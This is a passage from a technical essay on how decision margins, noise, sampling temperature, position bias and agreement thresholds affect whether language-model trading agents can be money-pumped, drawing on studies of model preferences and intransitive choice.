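per person. This is highest when r = 10/(2(10 + m)), which gives 100/(4(10 + m)). A $2 margin cuts the seller's earnings from $2.50 to $2.08, and a $10 margin, as large as the most a buyer can lose, only halves them. Against normal noise with s at $2, a $2 margin cuts the trader's best earnings by four-fifths. The difference is that this seller decides how often buyers will be misled, and can adjust the lottery to fit the margin.

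Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can happen in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. The asset never pays anything, so a buyer can profit only by reselling it at a higher price. Their earlier working paper, *Money pumps in the market* (2006), adds that the market mechanism limits how far the exploitation can go. An agent that buys in a market may therefore need less protection than one facing a single seller who designs the offer. But its buying rule still has the same weakness, so some exploitation remains possible.

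### The optimizer's curse

An agent can be too optimistic about the trades it accepts even if nobody is trying to exploit it. The highest of several noisy estimates probably has a favourable error, so the option chosen tends to turn out worse than estimated. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, a name that the statistics post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

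Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they replaced most of their original figures after finding a mistake in the simulation. If the options are equally good, the chosen one turns out 0.85 worse than its estimate on average. If their true values are 1 apart, this average disappointment is 0.54, more than double the 0.22 originally published, and the choice is correct 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is correct 98% of the time.

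A decision margin has a closely related effect. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) describes the overvaluation that arises whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Raising the threshold can increase the overvaluation. If offers are fair on average and s and w are both $2, an agent with no margin overestimates the trades it accepts by an average of $1.13. With a $2 margin, the average overestimate rises to $1.83, because the margin raises the estimates of accepted trades by more than it raises their true value.

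An agent subject to the curse doesn't necessarily need a margin. In the example, the true gain is on average half the apparent one, so a trade that looks worth $3 has an expected gain of $1.50. The correction reduces the expected gain without making it negative, so the agent should still accept. The same is true if the agent picked the trade as the best of ten offers. As long as the errors are independent and the agent has M, w and s right, its corrected estimate of each offer depends only on how that offer looks, not on the other nine.

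An agent is more likely to accept a worthless swap when it has several to choose from. With no margin and a negligible fee, it accepts a single worthless swap half the time. If it is shown three at once, it will find at least one attractive 87.5% of the time, assuming it knows what its own holding is worth and errs independently about each offer. A margin of 0.82 standard deviations would bring this back down to half. The margin is worth having here because the offers are bad, and the curse only makes the agent more likely to accept them.

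### Should the agent correct its estimates instead?

These results suggest an objection to margins in general. An agent that knows its valuations are noisy could correct them and then accept any trade with a positive expected gain, so a fixed margin seems a crude substitute for that correction.

In the first case above, correcting every estimate towards M and accepting the positive ones leads to the same choices as leaving the estimates alone and using a margin of −M × s²/w². In *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, Steiner and Stewart make the related argument that people with noisy but unbiased perception overvalue whatever they choose. The working-paper version includes a bias towards the status quo among the features of the best correction. The abstract of the version published in 2016 mentions only the overweighting of unlikely events, so the link to a trading margin is tentative.

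Correcting each estimate for its own noise works better than using a single margin when the noise differs between offers. Suppose half the offers are swaps between similar things, with s at $1, and half are between dissimilar things, with s at $3. In both cases, M is −$1 and w is $2. The best margin is 25 cents for the similar things and $2.25 for the dissimilar ones. An agent with no margin earns 17.7 cents per offer. It earns 19.4 cents with the best single margin, about 70 cents, and 21.7 cents if it corrects each estimate for its own noise. The single margin therefore provides less than half of the possible improvement.

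It is hard to know how much to correct. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024) shows how a sensible-looking method goes wrong. An entrepreneur considers projects whose returns are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a fixed maximum. The estimates of these returns are sometimes exactly right and otherwise random. To correct them, the entrepreneur calculates how far the estimates for past projects exceeded the results on average, and subtracts that amount. But the records cover only the projects that went ahead, which are the ones with high estimates.

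Suppose a project costs 40 cents and returns at most $1, and the estimate of its return is right half the time. An estimate of 30 cents then means an expected return of 40 cents, because there is an even chance that the estimate is meaningless and the project is an average one, worth 50 cents. The entrepreneur should therefore accept anything estimated above 30 cents, which is a negative margin. But an entrepreneur who starts by accepting everything estimated above 40 cents finds that those estimates were 10 cents too high on average, and raises the cutoff to 50 cents. The estimates for the next set of accepted projects are 12.5 cents too high on average, so the cutoff rises again, and it eventually settles at 53.3 cents.

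The average profit per project considered is 12.3 cents with the best cutoff, 12 cents with no correction and 10.9 cents with the entrepreneur's correction, so the entrepreneur would earn more by leaving the estimates biased. Antler and Bachi suggest that this may help explain why firms demand returns well above their cost of capital. An agent can avoid the mistake by working out the average result separately for each level of estimate. It can also follow up a sample of the offers it refused, though their results are often impossible to observe.

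The main argument for a fixed margin is that it doesn't need a model of the counterparty. Even Glosten and Milgrom's dealer has to know what share of customers are insiders. A dealer who believes it is 10% when it is really 30% will charge $6.50 for shares that are worth $7.50 on average when a customer wants to buy them. Relying on a trading agent's records is no safer, because a trader can make fair offers until the agent trusts them and then start making bad ones. A fixed margin limits the expected loss per offer on worthless trades, whatever fee the trader charges, as long as the noise is fresh and has a known shape.

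The value of this protection depends on how many traders are hostile. In the next table, s is $2. Honest offers are fair on average, with w also at $2. Hostile traders offer worthless swaps and charge the fee that earns them the most given the agent's margin.

| Margin | Gain per honest offer | Loss per hostile offer | Hostile share above which the margin beats none |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.564 | $0.340 | – |
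| $0.50 | $0.555 | $0.240 | 8% |
| $1 | $0.530 | $0.163 | 16% |
| $2 | $0.439 | $0.067 | 31% |

A small margin is worth its cost even if few offers are hostile. A margin of 50 cents costs less than a cent per honest offer, because the trades it blocks are nearly as likely to be bad as good, and it saves 10 cents per hostile offer. The best margin is zero when all offers are honest, but it is positive when any are hostile, and about 30 cents when 10% are.

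A margin limits an agent's losses even without a model of the counterparty, but the agent can't tell how wide a margin is worthwhile unless it has some idea of how many offers are hostile. An agent with good records for some kinds of offer can correct its estimates for those and add a small margin in case the offers change.

The very wide margins needed to survive a long series of hostile offers are much harder to justify. A margin of $8.70 limits the expected loss over a million hostile offers to $1, but it reduces the agent's gain per honest offer from 56 cents to half a cent. It beats having no margin only if more than 62% of offers are hostile.

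## How does sampling temperature set the noise in a language model's choices?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, then draws one at random, favouring higher scores. If the model must answer an offer with one word, "accept" or "refuse", that draw is the only new noise in its choice, and we can calculate the size of that noise exactly.

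### From logits to a choice

The softmax rule turns logits into probabilities. It divides each logit by the sampling temperature T, raises e to the result, and divides by the total over all tokens. Suppose that "accept" and "refuse" are the only tokens with any real chance, and write z for the logit of "accept" minus the logit of "refuse". Then

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With a logit gap of 2, the model accepts about 98% of the time at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2.

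This is the same rule as a random utility model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel error, multiplied by T, to each logit and then picking the highest total. The proof is short for two tokens. A standard Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If the error on "accept" is x before multiplying by T, "accept" wins whenever the error on "refuse" is below x + z/T, which has probability exp(−e^(−x) × e^(−z/T)). To average over x, we multiply by the Gumbel density, e^(−x) × exp(−e^(−x)), and integrate. Substituting y = e^(−x) gives

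∫₀^∞ exp(−y × (1 + e^(−z/T))) dy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

which is the softmax rule again.

The difference between the two Gumbel errors is logistic, with a standard deviation of about 1.8T logits, so doubling the temperature doubles the noise. Economists who fit this model to people have to infer the utilities from choices and assume a distribution for the errors. With a language model, a researcher can often read the logits directly, and the sampling rule makes the noise logistic, so there is no need to estimate its tail.

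### Converting a margin into dollars

To express the noise in money, we need to know how strongly the logits respond to money. Suppose each extra dollar of gain raises the logit gap by k. With a fee f and a margin m,

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − f − m)/T))

and s is about 1.8 × T/k. For a worthless trade with a negligible fee, the margin that holds acceptance to a probability p is

m = (T/k) × ln((1 − p)/p)

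If k is 0.1 logits per dollar and p is 1%, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the margin is about $46 at temperature 1 and $23 at temperature 0.5. The next table also gives the margins that keep the risk of accepting even one worthless trade at 1% over a longer series of offers.

| Temperature | s | One offer | 1,000 offers | 1,000,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $9 | $23 | $58 | $92 |
| 1 | $18 | $46 | $115 | $184 |
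| 2 | $36 | $92 | $230 | $368 |

The margin also blocks fewer good trades at a lower temperature. With the one-offer margins, the model accepts 17% of trades worth $30 after the fee at temperature 1, and 80% at temperature 0.5.

The noise depends only on the ratio T/k, so doubling how strongly the logits respond to money has the same effect as halving the temperature. A developer can estimate k by showing the model offers with known gains and fitting a line to the logit gap as a function of gain. The slope is k. If the developer also controls the sampling, the simplest way to apply a margin m is to subtract k × m (4.6 logits in the example) from the logit of "accept" before dividing by the temperature.

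### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested whether models' one-token choices behave like those of an agent with a stable utility function. They used seven models with public weights and five proprietary ones, all answering without reasoning first. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return, from 2% to 18%, and a standard deviation, from 10% to 55%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model filled in a letter. The researchers read the logits of the public models. In most tests of the proprietary models, they repeated each question 20 to 50 times at temperature 1 and counted the answers, but they used token probabilities from Google's model for some tests.

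They ran six tests of consistency, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favours A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
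| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 for transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so about one in seven of its scored chains formed a cycle. Sampling error may explain some of those cycles, since the researchers had only 25 answers per question in each order, but both OpenAI models scored 1.000 with the same number of answers.

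The transitivity test records only which option the model favours after averaging over both orders of presentation. It shows that lasting cycles are rare but doesn't measure the noise in single choices, so a model with a perfect score can still choose in a cycle when it samples its answers.

How noisy the single choices are depends on the logits. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function of the form

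utility = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. They also estimated how many logits one unit of utility is worth, with the other term held fixed so that one unit equals one percentage point of return. The answer ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B). At temperature 1, holding acceptance of a worthless swap to 1% would take a margin of about 3 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 119 for Llama. No portfolio in the study returned more than 18%, so a margin that wide would block every trade. Llama scored 0.994 for transitivity, so a model can have a consistent ranking and still be far too noisy to trade on it.

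All twelve models were averse to risk, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The fitted utilities imply that Qwen 3 (8B) picks the riskier portfolio 73% of the time, and that Ministral 3 picks the safer one 67% of the time. At temperature 0.5, those figures would rise to 88% and 80%.

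These attitudes depend heavily on the prompt's wording, although the researchers describe them as innate. Llama's β was 0.0091 with the main prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 with a compact table. Ministral was the most risk-averse model in the main experiment, but its β fell from 0.011 to 0.004 with either of the other prompts, low enough for it to switch to the riskier portfolio in the example. Wording also changed how many logits a percentage point corresponded to, by a factor of nearly two for Llama. A margin calibrated on one form of offer may therefore be much too narrow for another.

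### Errors that a lower temperature does not remove

The models did badly on two of the six tests. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 for reflexivity because they nearly always picked the same position or letter. The models also changed their odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appeared. Gemma 4 had the lowest score on this test, 0.122, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 logits if every comparison shifted equally. A shift of that size would raise the probability of choosing a portfolio from 50% to 94%.

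The scores measure changes in odds, which makes noisy models look better than they are. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored highest, at 0.920, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.16 logits. Measured in returns, however, Llama was more easily swayed than Gemma, because its shift was equivalent to about 4 percentage points of return, while Gemma's shift of 2.7 logits was equivalent to less than 2.

Results in Buchanan and Foster's appendix show that position bias can decide a model's choice even when the portfolios differ. They showed the seven public models each pair in both orders and counted how often the model picked the same position both times. This happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and 42% of pairs chosen to be nearly equal in value, but never in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. These results contradict their main text, where they argue that position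 bias has no economic consequence because it decides choices only when the portfolios are the same.

A money pump works best with things of nearly equal value, so the 42% figure is more relevant. Suppose a model holds A and must choose between keeping it and taking B, which it values equally. If listing an option first adds 1.4 logits, roughly the average bias of Qwen 3 (14B), then at 0.1 logits per dollar the model chooses as if the first option were worth $14 more. A trader who always lists the new item first can swap A for B and then B for A, charging just under $14 each time.

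Lowering the temperature does not help here. It makes the bias more reliable, since a model that always takes the highest logit takes the favoured position every time. If b is the bias in logits, holding acceptance of a worthless trade to 1% takes a margin of

m = (b + 4.6 × T) / k

With a bias of 1.4 logits, the required margin is $60 at temperature 1, $37 at temperature 0.5 and just over $14 at temperature zero. The agent can remove most of this bias by asking the question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps, as Buchanan and Foster did. The subtraction cancels the bias, which has the same sign in both orders, and keeps the preference, which changes sign.

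Training can also reduce these errors. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow chosen utility functions, and also penalized position bias and reactions to irrelevant options. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both copies. The value of a percentage point rose from 0.039 logits to 1.00 in the first copy and 0.72 in the second, which would cut the 1% margin from 119 points to about 5 in the first and 6 in the second. But the training covered only portfolio choices, and 5 of 120 chains in the second copy formed cycles.

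### When the model reasons first

The formula assumes that the model's answer is its first token. A model that reasons before answering samples hundreds or thousands of tokens, and by the time it reaches the last one, the reasoning has usually settled the answer. The overall chance of acceptance is

sum over all possible reasoning texts r of: P(r) × P(accept given r)

For example, suppose 60% of the reasoning texts end in favour of a trade and 40% against it, and the final logit gap is then 10 towards the answer the reasoning supports. At temperature 1, the last token matches the reasoning more than 99.99% of the time, so the model accepts about 60% of the time. Temperature still affects the acceptance rate because it affects every token of the reasoning, but no simple formula gives the size of the effect.

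Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured how reasoning affects the noise. Models played matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two actions. The matcher does better if the actions match, and the mismatcher does better if they differ. Foster gave the matcher an extra prize of two, four or eight times the base prize for matching on one of the actions. In equilibrium, the matcher picks each action half the time, whatever the size of the extra prize.

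Three models with public weights played at temperature 1, both with and without reasoning. The table shows how often two replies to the same prompt agreed. The ranges cover the three prize levels.

| Model | Matcher, reasoning off | Matcher, reasoning on | Mismatcher, reasoning off | Mismatcher, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 60–77% | 99% | 54–64% | 58–97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97–100% | 99–100% | 83–100% | 73–84% |
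| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 54–55% | 94–100% | 55–56% | 87–100% |

Coin flips would produce 50% agreement. Reasoning made the replies more consistent in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, role and prize, and less consistent in four, three of which had Gemma 4 as the mismatcher. Foster read ten of Gemma 4's replies in that role, selecting five for each action. In all ten, the model computed the equilibrium correctly. It then chose the action with the larger equilibrium weight in five replies and used the players' joint earnings as a tie-breaker in the other five. This looks more like switching between ways of ranking the actions than adding a Gumbel error to a fixed utility, so the logistic tail may not hold when a model reasons.

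Replies can also agree closely because a model repeats the same error. At the lowest prize, the two actions are equally good for the matcher, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed one in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. In Buchanan and Foster's study, reasoning increased position bias in all four models tested. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the bias rose from the equivalent of about 4 percentage points of return to about 14. Reasoning tends to reduce random variation between replies, but it can leave an inconsistency that a trader can exploit every time.

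A k measured on one-token answers may not apply to long ones either. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that five small models favoured in short answers to moral dilemmas with those they put first in long lists of arguments, and found only a weak correlation. Part of the mismatch may arise because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks.

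### What users can see and set

In Foster's results without reasoning, higher temperatures also made choices noisier, as expected. As the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.25, the share of Qwen3.8's replies that gave the less common answer to a prompt rose from 9% to 31%. Gemma 4's share rose only from 1.5% to 6.9% between temperatures 0.25 and 1.5, probably because its logit gaps were large. At temperature 2, about 13% of Gemma's replies in the game were invalid, because a high temperature also makes tokens that are not answers more likely. The 73% acceptance rate in the opening example does not account for invalid replies.

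Another common setting, top-p, changes the tail of the noise. It limits the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Buchanan and Foster set it to 1, which turns it off, because at lower values the choice probabilities no longer follow the softmax formula. A lower value could still be useful for a trading agent. With top-p at 0.95, a model that gives "refuse" a probability above 95% always refuses. At temperature 1 and 0.1 logits per dollar, the agent accepts about 5% of worthless trades with a $29 margin and none with a $30 margin, however often the trader repeats the offer. Without top-p, the agent needs a $184 margin to keep the risk of accepting any of a million such offers to 1%. The cutoff puts a limit on the logistic noise, although biases such as position bias can still push a bad trade past it.

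Many commercial models don't give users these controls. OpenAI's developer reference, *Create chat completion*, says that support for settings differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried a temperature of 0.1 with GPT-5 nano got an error saying that only the default of 1 was available. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes a similar error for token probabilities on reasoning models, though one user got some token probabilities from GPT-5.1.

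Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that the model always decides how much to think, and that trying to disable thinking or write the start of its answer returns an error. Developers therefore can't force the immediate one-token answer that the formula describes. They can measure such a model's noise only by repeating offers and counting the answers.

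### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so there is no sampling noise. It accepts every trade whose apparent gain exceeds its margin and refuses the rest. Its valuations can still be wrong, and errors that depend on which options are paired or the order they appear in can produce cycles. The same wording always gets the same answer, but a trader can reword an offer to get a different error.

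Even at temperature zero, a model may answer the same prompt differently. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at this setting as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible. One cause is rounding error, which can change when servers add the same numbers in a different order. A tiny difference in a logit matters only when two tokens are almost tied, so for one-token answers this noise should be far smaller than sampling noise. But a trader can look for prompts that produce near-ties and repeat them. If a model reasons before answering, one different token early on can also change its conclusion.

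### A margin in the prompt or in code

A developer can write the margin into the prompt by telling the model, for example, to accept only if the gain exceeds the fee by at least $20. Alternatively, the model can state what each thing is worth, and code can calculate the gain, subtract the fee, and check whether at least $20 remains. Noise affects the model's decision in the first method and its stated values in the second.

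| Step | Margin in the prompt | Margin in code |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing the things | Noise from reasoning, wording and order | The same, plus noise in writing the figures |
| Applying the margin | The model may misjudge or ignore it | Exact |
| Giving the answer | Noise from sampling the last token | None |

Raising a margin stated in the prompt by $20 may not lower the logit gap by 20 × k, so the developer has to measure the effect by varying the stated margin and recording how acceptance changes. If the model answers in one token, sampling also adds noise. Suppose the model's estimate of the gain has normal errors with a standard deviation s of $10, whether the margin is in the prompt or in code. Suppose also that, with the prompt margin, the accept-or-refuse token is sampled at temperature 1 with k = 0.1 logits per dollar. To hold acceptance of worthless trades to 1%, the code margin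 must be $23, while the prompt margin must have the effect of about $51. The difference shrinks if the model reasons before answering, because the last token then adds little noise.

Foster's second experiment gives indirect evidence on how well models follow numbers in a prompt. Six models, including three proprietary ones, had to choose an action with a stated probability, such as one third. With reasoning on but no tools, they missed the stated probabilities by 15 to 19 percentage points on average, mostly because they kept choosing the more likely action. When they could request a random number from a tool, the average error fell to between 1 and 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

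Applying a margin requires no randomness, so it is a different task from producing a probability. The results with the tool are a closer match, because the model had to compare a number with a threshold. Of about 16,000 choices made after a draw, only eight were inconsistent with both correct ways to use the number. This check misses some errors, because any choice fits one of the two ways when the stated probability is one half. Still, it suggests that models can apply a threshold well when they have an explicit number to compare with it. In a trade, they have to produce that number themselves, and most of the noise probably enters at that step.

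Models also don't always use a safeguard that the prompt makes optional. In matching pennies, Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of decisions at the lowest prize but in only 7% at the two higher prizes, where its reasoning favoured one action. A model might similarly drop its margin when an offer looks attractive, especially if the trader argues against the margin. Code applies the margin to every offer, although the trader can still try to influence the valuations.

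When a model writes a valuation in dollars, it samples the digits, and a different first digit changes the value far more than a different last one. The errors therefore may not follow a logistic distribution, and a few could be very large. Code can remove the most extreme errors by discarding values too far from a market price. It should also treat a missing figure as a refusal, since not every model can be forced to supply one. Fable 5.1, for example, rejects requests that force it to call a particular tool, so Anthropic advises naming the tool in the instructions instead.

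It is probably better to ask for both values in one reply than in two, because a model's errors within the same reply may partly cancel out, as people's errors did in the direct choices that Loomes and colleagues studied. Code cannot correct lasting inconsistencies in the stated values, so the margin must also allow for them.

If the logits are available, the developer can avoid both sampling and written figures. The code reads the logit gap with the options in each order, takes half the difference between the two gaps, and accepts the trade if the result is above k × m. For a fixed wording, this leaves no sampling noise and little position bias, so the margin only has to cover errors in the model's valuation and in the estimate of k.

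## What share of repeated choices should agree before an agent trades?

Code can use a model's token probabilities to calculate the share of repeated choices in which the model would accept an offer. The agent can then act on this share instead of on a single answer. With an agreement threshold L, it trades only if it would choose the trade in more than a share L of repeated choices. An L of one half is a simple majority, and an L of 0.9 requires more than nine choices in ten. The calculations below assume that the agent knows its shares exactly. Figures without a named source come from these calculations.

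### From a share to a sum of money

Under Fechnerian error, an agent without a margin accepts a trade with probability F((d − f)/s). This is above L exactly when

d − f > s × F⁻¹(L)

where F⁻¹(L) is the number of standard deviations at which F reaches L. The agreement threshold therefore equals a decision margin of s × F⁻¹(L). For logistic noise, the margin is

m = c × ln(L / (1 − L))

where c is the scale of the noise, about 0.55 s. With s at $2, thresholds of two-thirds, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to margins of $0.76, $2.42 and $5.07. With normal noise, the margins are $0.86, $2.56 and $4.65.

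An agreement threshold protects against bad trades better than an ordinary margin of the same size. A large enough error can get a bad trade past an ordinary margin, but the share of repeated choices that agree averages over the errors, so an agent that acts on it gives the same answer to the same offer every time. Across a million worthless offers, logistic noise required an ordinary margin of 10.2 standard deviations, but this agent can refuse them all by requiring only a simple majority before it trades.

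Trembles also become harmless if they affect only the choices the agent counts, not the final act of trading. An agent that trembles 2.8% of the time would choose a terrible trade in 1.4% of repetitions, far below any sensible threshold. But it would choose an excellent trade in at most 98.6% of them, so with an L of 0.99 it would never trade.

If Fechnerian error is the only problem, the agent has no reason to require more than a simple majority. The share of choices favoring a trade exceeds one half exactly when the true gain exceeds the fee, so the agent accepts every good trade and no bad ones. A higher threshold makes sense if the agent has to estimate its shares from a few samples, or if its choices don't come from a single ranking with noise added.

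For a language model that answers in one token, the share also depends on the sampling temperature. An L of 0.9 requires a logit gap of 2.2 at temperature 1 but only 0.22 at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the model's repeated choices agree more often without changing how it values the options, so a developer should set the temperature before choosing L. At temperature zero, every share is 0% or 100%, so the threshold has no effect.

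### Thresholds and semiorders

An option x beats y if the agent chooses x over y more than a share L of the time, where L is at least one half. If the agent's choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, this relation is a semiorder for any such L. One of Scott and Suppes's three conditions for a semiorder is that no option beats itself. That holds here, so only the other two need a proof.

- Suppose w beats x and y beats z. If the agent chooses w over y at least half the time, it must choose w over z at least as often as y over z, so w beats z. Otherwise it chooses y over w more than half the time, so it must choose y over x at least as often as w over x, and y beats x.
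- Suppose w beats x and x beats y, and take any further option z. If the agent chooses x over z at least half the time, it must choose w over z at least as often as w over x, so w beats z. Otherwise it chooses z over x more than half the time, and by the same reasoning z beats y.

Each threshold L gives its own semiorder, and a stricter threshold leaves more pairs undecided. Roberts (1969), in *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*, compared various formal definitions of probabilistic consistency for preferences that vary. Almost all of these definitions are equivalent, and they more or less amount to requiring a consistent family of semiorders.

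People often violate the strong condition, but a weaker one, moderate stochastic transitivity, is enough to prevent cycles at any threshold. It requires the agent to choose A over C at least as often as the smaller of its rates of choosing A over B and B over C. If A beats B and B beats C, both rates are above L, so A beats C as well. The relation may still not be a semiorder.

In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) use relations like these to compare how consistent agents are. Following Peter Fishburn, they keep the options from each menu that the agent chooses at least λ times as often as its most frequent choice. For two options, this is an agreement threshold of L = 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of one half gives an L of two-thirds. Because the best λ depends on the setting, they score an agent by the proportion of λ values at which its choices are consistent.

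In some models, the agent has a threshold of its own. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* studies an agent that first discards any option clearly worse than another, then chooses at random among the rest, with probabilities proportional to their values. Both steps use the same scale of value, and the first follows a semiorder. Suppose the agent discards an option when another is worth more than twice as much. It then chooses the better of two options every time if that option is worth more than twice the other, and at most two-thirds of the time otherwise. Every L from two-thirds up to just below 1 gives the same relation, so the exact choice of L hardly matters. A language model with top-p at 0.95 also behaves like this.

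Horan offers two readings of the first step. The agent may ignore options that are unlikely to turn out best, or it may choose them so rarely that a small sample never includes such a choice. If the second reading is right, 50 refusals in a row don't show that the agent will always refuse. *Stochastic semi-orders* (Horan, 2021) develops a more general model that combines Luce's semiorders with Luce's later theory of random choice.

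### When the majority goes round in a circle

Suppose an agent switches at random among three rankings, each listed from best to worst:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Like the adviser who picks the nearest meeting place, the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. If it acts on a simple majority of its repeated choices, it will always swap C for B, B for A and A for C, paying a fee each time. It would lose less by acting on single choices, since it would then accept each offer only two-thirds of the time.

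A threshold of two-thirds stops this cycle, and it stops every other three-option cycle that a mixture of rankings can produce. The proof extends the triangle inequality to a loop of n options. A ranking can place at most n − 1 of them above the next one in the loop, because doing so all the way round would put the first option above itself. Averaging over the rankings, with any weights, gives

P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≤ n − 1

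where each P is the share of choices that favour one step. If every share were above (n − 1)/n, the sum would be above n − 1, which is impossible. At least one step must therefore fail when L is (n − 1)/n, and the agent refuses it. A fee doesn't weaken the proof, since it can only lower the shares.

No lower threshold is safe for every mixture. Suppose there are n rankings, each formed by moving the top option of the previous one to the bottom. Every step then gets a share of exactly (n − 1)/n. An L of 0.9 therefore rules out cycles of up to ten options, but not a cycle of eleven, where each share can reach 10/11, or about 0.909.

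The same arithmetic applies to elections, with voters in place of rankings. *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* (2015) uses the equivalent result that l candidates cannot form a loop in which each beats the next with more than (l − 1)/l of the votes.

This pattern occurs in individual people. Ok and Tserenjigmid pooled Tversky's data with those of Regenwetter and colleagues, and found that 4 of the 26 participants violated weak stochastic transitivity even though a mixture of rankings could explain their choices. On Ok and Tserenjigmid's index, where 1 is fully consistent, an agent that switches evenly among the three rankings above scores one half. They argue that such an agent isn't fully rational even though each of its rankings is, and compare it to a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to take republican or socialist positions.

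The margin needed to protect against cycles grows fairly slowly with their length. When L is (n − 1)/n, L/(1 − L) equals n − 1, so the equivalent margin under logistic noise is c × ln(n − 1). With s at $2, the margin is $0.76 for three options, $2.42 for ten and $5.07 for a hundred.

An agent with only a few rankings can do better still. Suppose it follows its most common ranking a share h of the time. That ranking must go against at least one step of any loop, so the agent chooses that step at most 1 − h of the time. With five rankings, h is at least one fifth, and an L of 0.8 rules out cycles of any length. If the agent also makes Fechnerian errors or trembles while following a ranking, it still chooses that step at most half the time when following its most common ranking. The limit then rises to 1 − h/2, or 0.9 with five rankings.

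### Independent valuations

A mixture of rankings allows the options' values to rise and fall together. If the values vary independently, majorities can still form a cycle, but the shares can't get as high. Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959, using steel bars as an example. It's possible for bars of type A to usually be stronger than bars of type B, B than C, and C than A.

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) illustrates the paradox with three investment portfolios. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B always pays $3 million, and C pays $2 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $5 million. A pays more than B two-thirds of the time, and B pays more than C two-thirds of the time. But C pays more than A five times in nine, because A pays more only when A yields $4 million and C yields $2 million.

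Changing the probabilities from 2/3 to x evens out the three shares. A then beats B, and B beats C, with probability x, while C beats A with probability 1 − x². These are equal when

x = 1 − x²

which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. No other choice of three independent values raises the smallest share above this. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) cites a proof by Kim and colleagues that three dice can reach every rational winning probability between one half and this limit.

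For four options, the limit is two-thirds. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) notes that four dice invented by Bradley Efron reach it. As the number of options grows, the limit approaches three-quarters, a result that *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020) credits to Steinhaus, Trybula, Chang and Usiskin. For n options, the limit is 1 − 1/(4 cos²(π/(n + 2))). The table compares this limit with the one for mixtures of rankings.

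| Options in the loop | Threshold for any mixture of rankings | Threshold for independent values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.750 |

An agent whose errors about each option are independent can therefore rule out cycles of any length with an L of three-quarters. But the study by Loomes and colleagues found correlated errors, so the agent should be wary of assuming independence.

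Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design the 11 sets of lotteries that Birnbaum later drew on for his experiment. Their students at the University of Warwick made every choice twice and ranked the lotteries in between. In the set of X, Y and Z described earlier, with prizes in pounds, someone who always picks the lottery more likely to win chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Cycles made up 59% of the first answers for this set, but they all went the other way, with students choosing Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. If each choice had been a fresh draw from a mixture of rankings, at most a third of the answers could have formed cycles.

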